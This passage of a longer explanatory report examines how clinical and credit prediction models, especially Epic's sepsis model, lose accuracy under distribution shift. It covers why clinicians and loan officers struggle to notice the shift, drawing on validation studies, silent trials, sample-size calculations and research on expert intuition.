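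Andonov and colleagues followed their models for longer. One model's AUROC fell from 0.951 on pre-pandemic data to 0.914 in the first wave, then recovered to 0.931 that summer and 0.944 in the second wave, although nobody had changed the model. Clinicians who distrusted it in April would have had to start trusting it again within months.

The researchers also retrained the model with first-wave data included, and the new version, with an AUROC of 0.907, did worse than the old one that summer. They concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early after a sudden change. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the new version had already scored lower than the old one in its initial validation. The retraining may have produced a worse model for reasons unrelated to COVID-19.

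Several other models barely declined. One of them, at Michigan, the hospital that had paused its sepsis alerts, predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran it on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021. The AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. The mean squared error worsened more, from 0.163 to 0.189. The researchers traced most of the difference to how the data were supplied and little to changes in patients or care. They had tested the model on a research database of cleaned and completed records, but a live model has only what staff have entered so far. However, the test began in July, so it missed the weeks when the sepsis alerts had surged.

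Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They found no significant change in AUROC from year to year and no surge in alerts, including for sepsis. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company, so they had some interest in a good result. They also compared whole years, which could have hidden a bad month or two in the spring of 2020. Still, the result suggests that the pandemic did not cause a surge in alerts from every sepsis model.

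*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) tracks a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The researchers had trained it without any COVID-19 patients, yet its AUROC averaged 0.78 in the year from October 2021, within the range of earlier tests. They checked it every month with control charts, which show whether a figure has moved further than its usual variation. Each month had about 250 patients, some 34 of whom had a positive culture, and monthly AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, so only a large decline would have stood out from the noise.

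Predictions made from stable facts may be less exposed to sudden changes in hospital routine. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a model that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis, using only information available at diagnosis. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on later patients and needed no recalibration. The Pennsylvania model, by contrast, relied on six months of tests, which the pandemic disrupted.

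### Who found the changes

Most of these studies cannot show whether clinicians would have noticed a failing model, because no clinician was using the model at the time.

| Model | Did staff use it? | Who assessed it, when and how |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Michigan | Yes | Nurses, within weeks, from the number of alerts |
| Hospital admission or death, US veterans | Yes | Kolla and colleagues, in 2023 and 2024, by comparing scores with outcomes |
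| Cancer deaths, Pennsylvania | Yes | Parikh and colleagues, by March 2022, with an interrupted time series |
| Emergency admissions, Southampton | No | Duckworth and colleagues, by 2021, from weekly accuracy on stored records |
| Deaths after surgery, Munich | No | Andonov and colleagues, by 2023, and Kagerbauer and colleagues, by 2024, on stored records |
| *C. difficile*, Michigan | No | Ötles and colleagues, by 2021, from a year of hidden live predictions |
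| Three conditions, two German hospitals | No | Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, by 2024, on stored records |
| Blood cultures, Amsterdam | No | Schinkel and colleagues, month by month from October 2021, with control charts |

Staff used three of the eight models, and there is a record of them noticing a change in one, the only one of the three that began flagging more patients. The veterans' score flagged as many people as before and the cancer model flagged fewer, and researchers found the changes in both models only many months or years later. This suggests that clinicians respond to how much work a model creates and are unlikely to notice a loss of accuracy that creates no extra work.

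Three cases are too few to establish this, and they may be unrepresentative because of how they became public. The Michigan pause is well known partly because the head of the committee wrote about it. Other hospitals may have switched off a model in 2020 after clinicians complained, without anyone publishing an account.

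## Did hospitals notice that a sepsis model worked less well for their patients?

A well-documented early case of a medical model doing worse at a new hospital is AAPHelp, a program that Tim de Dombal's team built in Leeds, England, to work out the most likely cause of acute abdominal pain from a patient's signs and symptoms. In 1971 it gave the correct diagnosis for 91.8% of about 300 patients, and Lilford recalls in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’* that it did better than specialist surgeons. When the team tested it in Copenhagen in 1976, 65% of its diagnoses were correct.

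*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 essay by Lea and Jones in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, retells the story, and A Country Doctor quotes it at length in *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*. Pancreatitis looked different in the two cities, possibly because drinking habits differed. Unlike the Leeds data, the Copenhagen data included patients with urinary stones or inflamed fallopian tubes. Danes also described their pain differently. De Dombal's group and Danish researchers discovered the failure by comparing the program's diagnoses with the correct ones, without having to wait for a doctor to become suspicious.

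The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts Michigan paused in April 2020, reached hundreds of American hospitals before anyone published a large independent test of this kind. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015 at three health systems other than Michigan, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

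Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from Epic's model for 27,697 Michigan patients across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Scores reached Michigan's alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have found 18% of the sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of about 7%. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis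 who had not received timely antibiotics.

### How much of the gap was distribution shift?

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so the lower AUROC at the new hospital is not clear evidence of distribution shift. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers required either clinical signs of sepsis as well as billing codes, or a match with the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong. In his view, the company had built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians" at the time they recognised it.

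Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. Across 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, they used one definition of sepsis and varied only which of the model's scores they counted. They judged the model on each patient's highest counted score.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
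|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical value because it includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, but it is higher than any result Epic had reported. Changing when scores are counted can therefore move the AUROC by more than the whole gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, even with the same patients. Distribution shift could still explain some of the gap, but measuring it would require applying Michigan's method to patients at the three health systems that supplied Epic's data.

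The last row of the table includes only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from decisions doctors had already made. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as "cueing in on" tests and treatments.

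The drop to an AUROC of 0.47 probably overstates how much Epic's model relied on doctors' orders, though. Cutting off the scores at the first order also leaves the model with less information, which would lower any model's AUROC. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.09 of that came from the earlier cut-off and the rest from its reliance on orders.

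This weakness is hard for a doctor to notice, because an alert for a patient she is already treating for sepsis seems correct. Finlayson and colleagues advise doctors to compare a model's output with their own judgment, but in this case the comparison would falsely reassure her.

### Differences between hospitals

Comparisons that use the same definition and method at every hospital give better evidence of distribution shift. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from the pandemic years. The model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients. According to University of Michigan IHPI, the researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in these patients, and that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals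 with less severely ill patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger spread. The study tested the first version of the model and its successor at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The written definition was the same throughout, so it cannot explain that range. Doctors' habits might explain some of it, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if they order both a culture and antibiotics.

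A model can have a low AUROC at a hospital with very sick patients even if its risk estimates are right, because patients are hard to rank when nearly all of them are seriously ill. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found lower AUROCs in units with sicker patients within a single health system, Mass General Brigham in New England. The second version's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. This could happen under pure covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but each kind of patient has the same risk as before. At Michigan, however, the first version's calibration was also poor.

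Staff at different hospitals would have formed very different impressions of the model. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports a positive predictive value of 44% at a threshold of 5 in five Colorado hospitals in 2017. A nurse there would have found sepsis in nearly half of the flagged patients, compared with one in eight at Michigan. Much of the difference is because 18% of the Colorado stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% at Michigan. By Bayes' rule, the Colorado sensitivity of 66% and false positive rate of about 19% would give a positive predictive value of only 20% at Michigan's sepsis rate. The Colorado researchers also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes alone and included scores recorded after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

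The first version also did badly in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The researchers attributed much of the poor performance to a patient population that was mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than the one Epic had used. They may be right, but they did not report the model's accuracy for each group, and alerts also came late in Michigan and Colorado.

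### Why the measurements came so late

Hospitals had reasons to adopt the model without testing it. Federal agencies judge them on their sepsis results, and more than half of American hospitals already used Epic's software. Epic's own accuracy figures looked good. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

A hospital that did check might still have been satisfied with the model. In Colorado, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score that the hospitals already used. Bennett and colleagues reasonably concluded that the new model was better. They also reported that it reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, which they thought might be partly because it did not run in emergency departments. Kamran and colleagues measured the same weakness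 five years later. One of the Colorado study's co-authors worked for Epic, so the company had reason to know in 2019 that the alerts came late.

There is little sign that front-line staff were the first to report the problem. The studies from Colorado, Houston and Michigan are presented as research into a widely used tool and do not mention complaints from doctors or nurses. Michigan's nurses did complain in April 2020, before the 2021 validation was published, but their complaints were about the number of alerts during the pandemic, and the data for the validation already existed by then. Kamran and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, so the nurses may not have been seeing a loss of accuracy. However, medical journals rarely record complaints, and some hospitals may have handled them privately.

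Staff at a new hospital also lack the memory that Michigan's nurses had in 2020 of how the model behaved before. If the model has performed poorly since the hospital installed it, they have no better period to compare it with. A doctor who had used it elsewhere might notice a difference, but as the Colorado figures show, that might only reflect a difference in how common sepsis is.

Hospitals kept using the first version after the Michigan results were published. The Houston hospitals introduced it over a year later, in December 2022. In August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations still used it. By then there were many evaluations. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled them and put the model's mean AUROC at 0.65, TechTarget reports.

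Some of these organisations may have had good reasons to keep the model. It ranked patients fairly well at some sites, and Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which patients received antibiotics faster and did better. Dutta and colleagues cite another study, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. They warn that this study identified patients by billing codes and that staff may have begun to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Kamran and colleagues cite a third study, which found that the model did not speed up antibiotics.

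### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own records, which should reduce the harm from distribution shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, and the second version ranked patients better at all four. The table gives the results when each health system sets its threshold to find 60% of sepsis cases.

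| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Although all four had adjusted the model to their own patients, the same score still meant different things in different places. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss well over 40% of its cases. The figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

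The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant decline before treatment, but under Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

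The least favourable result comes from three hospitals near Boston that ran the second version without training it locally. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do. When they instead checked hour by hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUROC to 0.53.

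The hour-by-hour method is closer to the experience of nurses, who have to respond to an alert when it appears. But it produced much higher figures elsewhere, with Wong, Currey and colleagues finding AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. Local training and the method of calculation may each account for some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so their figures exclude any accuracy the model gained from the fact that sepsis usually appears early.

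### Silent trials

A hospital can test how well a model works for its own patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient records, but the hospital hides its scores from doctors and nurses. Analysts later use the records to work out which patients developed sepsis and when. They discard the scores that came too late, then count how many alerts each threshold would have produced and how many would have been correct. The hospital can then choose a threshold or decide not to use the model.

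The trial needs live records because a model may do better on a cleaned research database than on what staff have entered so far, as happened with Michigan's *C. difficile* model. The scores have to stay hidden because an alert can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have influenced their results in this way.

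Mass General Brigham ran a silent trial of the second version at its nine hospitals from March to August 2024, which let managers weigh the model's performance before any nurse received an alert. The health system had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from the previous year, then collected scores every 15 minutes during 198,494 new ones. At a threshold of 9, the model would have found 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would also have flagged 21% of all patients, about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, and about 220 of those would not have had sepsis.

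Analysts still have to decide what counts as sepsis, and that choice alone could make the model look better or worse. In the same trial, the AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. Dutta and colleagues caution that good accuracy in a silent trial does not show that patients will benefit from the alerts.

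Silent trials are much easier before a model goes live than afterwards. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The 2021 Michigan study avoided this problem by leaving out hospital stays in which staff could have received an alert.

Dutta and colleagues found no performance drift during their five-and-a-half-month trial, but the patients could change after it ended, for example the following winter. The trial would still give the hospital a baseline. If it showed that one flagged patient in nine had sepsis, and nurses later found sepsis in only one in twenty, they would have a reason to ask what had changed.

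## Why is a shift hard to see from individual cases?

A distribution shift is a change in how often something happens across many cases, so a single case can hardly ever reveal it. Among the veterans with the highest risk scores, the share who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. In either period, nobody would have been surprised if a flagged man with heart failure had stayed at home all winter or ended up in intensive care.

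Each outcome gives very little evidence about whether the rate has changed. A flagged veteran is 1.05 times as likely to stay well at the later rate as at the earlier one (85.7% divided by 81.7%), and 1.28 times as likely to go into hospital or die at the earlier rate as at the later one. Suppose a doctor knew both rates, initially thought them equally likely and weighed every outcome perfectly. If the rate had fallen, the doctor would need to see about 530 patients, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it had.

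In practice she is more likely to go by her impression of the last few dozen patients. Of 50 flagged patients, she should expect about nine to go into hospital or die at the old rate and about seven at the new one. At the new rate, she would still see nine or more 28% of the time.

### How many cases it takes

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of cases needed to tell a new rate from a known old one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets it out. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of cases is:

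n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rate could have moved in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size. For the veterans, the two terms in the numerator are 0.758 and 0.294. The square of their sum is 1.107, and dividing by 0.04² gives about 690 flagged patients with known outcomes.

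A clinician who follows up five flagged patients a week would need more than two and a half years to see enough patients to detect the change, plus 90 days to learn the last outcomes. Testing only for a fall would reduce the number of patients needed to about 540, which would still take two years. Kolla and colleagues could measure the change because they had about 550,000 flagged veterans in each year.

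The same formula gives very different results for other changes. The second row of the table uses the nurse whose hospital had led her to expect sepsis in one in nine flagged patients, but who now finds it in one in twenty. The third row uses the LendingClub loans from 2013 and 2016. A patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day.

| Change | Cases needed | Must outcomes be known? |
|---|---|---|
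| Flagged veterans who go into hospital or die: 18.3% to 14.3% | 690 patients | Yes, after 90 days |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis: one in nine to one in twenty | 170 patients | Yes, usually within days |
| Borrowers who default: 15.6% to 23.3% | 190 loans | Yes, sometimes after years |
| Patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day: 9% to 21% | 57 patient-days | No |

The last row shows the rise in alerts at the 24 hospitals in the first weeks of the pandemic. A ward with 20 patients accumulates 57 patient-days in about three days. The comparison with the veterans is a little unfair, because the alert rate changed by twelve percentage points and theirs by only four. A four-point rise in the alert rate, from 9% to 13%, would still take only about 445 patient-days to detect, or just over three weeks on the same ward. Alerts accumulate this quickly because every patient counts towards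 the total every day, and nobody has to wait to find out who fell ill.

People can see a change in the number of alerts long before they can see a change in accuracy. This fits what happened at Michigan, where nurses complained within weeks.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, meaning that one case's result gives no information about another's. Patient-days break this assumption, since a patient who sets off an alert on Monday will often do so again on Tuesday. If each patient stays five days and the correlation between any two of those days is 0.5, the number needed triples to about 170 patient-days, which the ward still reaches in only nine days.

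Causes that affect everyone at once are a worse problem. A severe flu season could raise admissions among all of a clinician's flagged patients, and she would have to follow patients through several winters, not just more patients through the same one, to tell whether the change was lasting. The 9% and 21% are also averages. Wong and colleagues found that alert rates generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones, so some nurses would have had much less to notice.

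The formula also assumes that the old rate is known. A clinician who does not know it was 18.3% must estimate it from her own earlier patients, and would then need about 1,340 flagged patients from before the change and as many after it. At five a week, that would take more than ten years.

### Outcomes that come late, change or never appear

Even a clinician who kept a perfect tally could miss a shift, because some outcomes become known so late that they reflect conditions that no longer exist. A loan officer who learns this year that a borrower has defaulted may have approved the loan three years ago, and she has kept lending in the meantime.

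*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a stand-in for the later one. If a model predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check how well it predicts survival at five days. This shortens the wait but will miss a shift that mainly affects later deaths.

Treatment can also prevent the event that the model predicted. In the invented hospital, the model flagged 200 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those flagged went on to have the outcome. If staff respond to the flags and prevent the outcome in 28 of those 50, only 22 flagged patients have it, and the positive predictive value falls from 25% to 11%. The shift in the earlier example caused the same fall, so staff on the ward may not be able to tell a model that has become less reliable from one that is helping them save lives.

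Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published hospital model. They assumed that staff treated some flagged patients who had gone untreated, and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured AUROC fell markedly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 made the positive predictive value look about 65% lower than it really was.

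Analysts could correct the invented hospital's figure by adding back the events that the alerts prevented, which returns it to (22 + 28) / 200, or 25%. But a doctor can't observe which patients would have fallen ill without her intervention. Analysts can estimate the number only if they have accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no data can confirm that they have. They could instead hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues see the same difficulty as with late silent trials, since clinicians may already rely on the alerts.

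Patients the model did not flag give cleaner evidence if the model affects treatment only through its alerts, but bad outcomes are rare among them. Kolla and colleagues' figures imply that the rate among unflagged veterans fell from 2.16% to 1.71%, and confirming a change that small would take more than 7,000 patients.

Treatment decisions can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would have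 benefited. These patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model ranks patients better than before, which gives doctors reason to trust it more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. They also show that if such a model is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes and is useless for deciding treatment. Anyone who judges a model by whether its predictions come true could therefore keep a harmful one or abandon a helpful one.

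An earlier decision can prevent anyone from seeing an outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that banks do not observe whether people they turned down would have repaid. A loan officer can therefore discover her mistaken approvals but not her mistaken refusals. If a shift makes the applicants she refuses more likely to repay, she cannot learn this from her own cases.

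The accepted borrowers are also an unusually easy test for a model, since they are the people it rated least risky. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model on them overstates its accuracy. The researchers had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which showed how the models did on the full range of applicants. Lenders rarely have such a sample, and approving loans at random costs money because some of those borrowers would normally have been refused for good reason.

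Overrides can make the missing outcomes harder to reconstruct. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject applicants with a court judgment against them even though the model rated them well. If the judgment is not among the model's inputs, the rejected applicants look the same in the data as the accepted ones, but they are probably riskier. An analyst who assumed the two groups would repay alike would overestimate how well the model performs. The overrides may therefore correct individual decisions while hiding a weakness in the model.

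Medicine has the same problem when doctors stop treating a patient they expect not to recover, because nobody then learns whether she would have recovered with continued treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to such patients. Using these estimates is better than ignoring the patients, but it tests the model against clinical judgment, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model and the experts share.

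### When expert intuition deserves trust

Professionals usually rely on intuition rather than calculation to decide that something is wrong. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposite sides of a long debate among psychologists about how far to trust such intuitions, set out two conditions for skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must have stable relationships between the available cues and what follows, and people must have a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

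Both conditions often hold when a ward doctor or nurse judges a patient. Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as a fairly predictable environment, and they describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could recognise serious infections before blood tests turned positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers' questions about particular babies brought out cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

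Judging the model is a different task, and the same people have little opportunity to learn it. A doctor may treat thousands of patients but see only a few shifts large enough to matter. If she suspects one, she may never find out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Concept shift also directly undermines the first condition.

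A loan officer is worse off, because the conditions are poor even for judging individual borrowers. Kahneman and Klein describe picking out the few loans that will default as a task with weak cues, and recommend leaving it to algorithms. Her feedback is slow and covers only the people she approved. To detect a shift, she would have to notice a change in a pattern she could already barely see.

Professionals also cannot easily sense when they have seen enough cases. Kahneman and Klein recall an early study in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in an experiment. The group chose poorly when they relied on intuition.

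People looking for a shift can also be too quick to see one. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) showed 30 people a series of red and blue balls drawn from a mostly red set that might at some point be replaced by a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw and how different the two sets were, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the correct ones.

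When the sets were similar and a switch was unlikely, participants overreacted. On average, they behaved as if a 1% chance of a switch were nearly 4%. When the sets were very different and a switch was more likely, they underreacted, treating a 10% chance as 6.5%. Even in the hardest condition, a blue ball was 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before it, which is stronger evidence than a single veteran's outcome provides, with ratios of 1.05 or 1.28. A clinician watching closely for a shift might therefore see one in an ordinary run of bad luck. However, the participants' only task was to look for a change, and a busy clinician may not be looking for one at all.

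Klein's research gives a more favourable picture of experts in unfamiliar situations. He and Kahneman agree that recognising an abnormal case is part of real expertise, and that some physicians can tell when a patient fits no disease they know. A doctor who notices a new disease this way does not need 690 patients. But she has only noticed something odd about one patient, and she still has to work out that the model will be wrong about others like him.

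### When people do notice

A single case can reveal a problem if it would almost never occur in a working system. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* describes a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital that made reminders appear for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions that his doctor order a mammogram and a Pap smear. Many users reported the fault immediately. The system produced about 860,000 more reminders than expected.

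Another fault at the hospital made a reminder recommend drugs such as aspirin to heart patients who were already taking them. Users began to report it almost at once, but the technical teams took several weeks to find the cause, which was a failure in a separate service that classified drugs.

A third fault went unnoticed for more than three years. The hospital reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed, but nobody updated the reminder. It kept working for existing patients and failed only for new ones, so the number of reminders was unaffected for the first year and then declined slowly. A researcher discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder didn't appear during a demonstration. By then the hospital had missed an estimated 9,774 reminders.

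People seem to respond more to abrupt changes than to gradual ones. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* describes an experiment in which players chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributions went up by 2.86 when a subsidy for contributing rose quickly and by 0.73 when the subsidy rose in small steps.

Even a sudden change can go unnoticed if it produces nothing for people to see. In 2009 a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead abruptly stopped appearing at the Boston hospital, apparently because someone had edited the wrong rule. It stayed off for 850 days, until someone repaired it without recording why. Researchers found the gap only later, when they plotted the history of all 201 active reminders.

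These systems followed fixed rules, and their errors were often obvious from the patient's record. But a risk model that has become less reliable rarely produces an impossible estimate. It might put a patient's risk at 18% when the true risk is 14%, and both figures look reasonable.

Reports from many people can reveal problems that each person would miss alone. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, most of the malfunctioning alerts in one collection were discovered because users reported them. The collection could not include malfunctions that nobody discovered, so it does not show that users notice most malfunctions.

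*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined the comments clinicians typed when they overrode alerts at Partners HealthCare, which includes the Boston hospital. Of the 282 alert rules in use, 120 had drawn at least ten comments. The researchers read a sample of comments for each of these 120 rules and checked the complaints against patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement. Some of these faulty rules had shown no change in alert volume.

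One alert warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. A clinician wrote "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", referring to the patient's potassium level, which was normal. Repairing the rule cut its alerts from 977 a week to 474.

The clinicians had corrected these cases, but nobody had combined their comments to detect the general fault. The comments were collected for audits and did not go to the people who maintained the alerts. A student found the first few angry remarks by chance. Counting comments did not help, because rules that drew comments more often were no more likely to be faulty. Searching for words that suggested annoyance worked better. Of the 20 rules this search ranked highest, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random 20. Partners now emails the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts.

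This method should work less well for distribution shift. A clinician can be certain that a patient's potassium is normal, but she can't tell from one patient's outcome that a risk estimate was four points too high. Pooling outcomes would be more useful than pooling complaints. Thirty clinicians who each followed up five flagged patients a week would reach 690 patients in under five weeks. They would have to record what happened to every flagged patient, including those who seemed unremarkable, because complaints don't show how often the model was right.

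## Do people trust a model less on cases unlike its training data?

If people trusted a model less on unfamiliar cases, they would have some protection against distribution shift without having to follow up hundreds of outcomes. A doctor can see at once that a patient is much younger than the hospital's usual patients, and a loan officer can see that an applicant works in a trade she has never dealt with. Several experiments have tested whether people behave this way by comparing cases that resemble a model's training data with cases that don't, which researchers call "out-of-distribution". Most participants were laypeople working online for small payments, and the results conflict.

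In one experiment, people relied on a model more for unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate, which is the opposite of what a safeguard requires. The experiment comes from Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), which studied reliance on a model under covariate shift. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports the result and describes it as surprising.

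### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In one, participants predicted whether an American defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In another, they predicted whether an American defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed which of five professions a person had from a short online biography.

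The researchers created a shift by leaving some cases out of the training data. The models for defendants learned only from people aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for biographies learned only from texts of at least 281 characters. They chose these cut-offs to maximize the models' loss of accuracy. Each participant then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how often the models and people without help were right.

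| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
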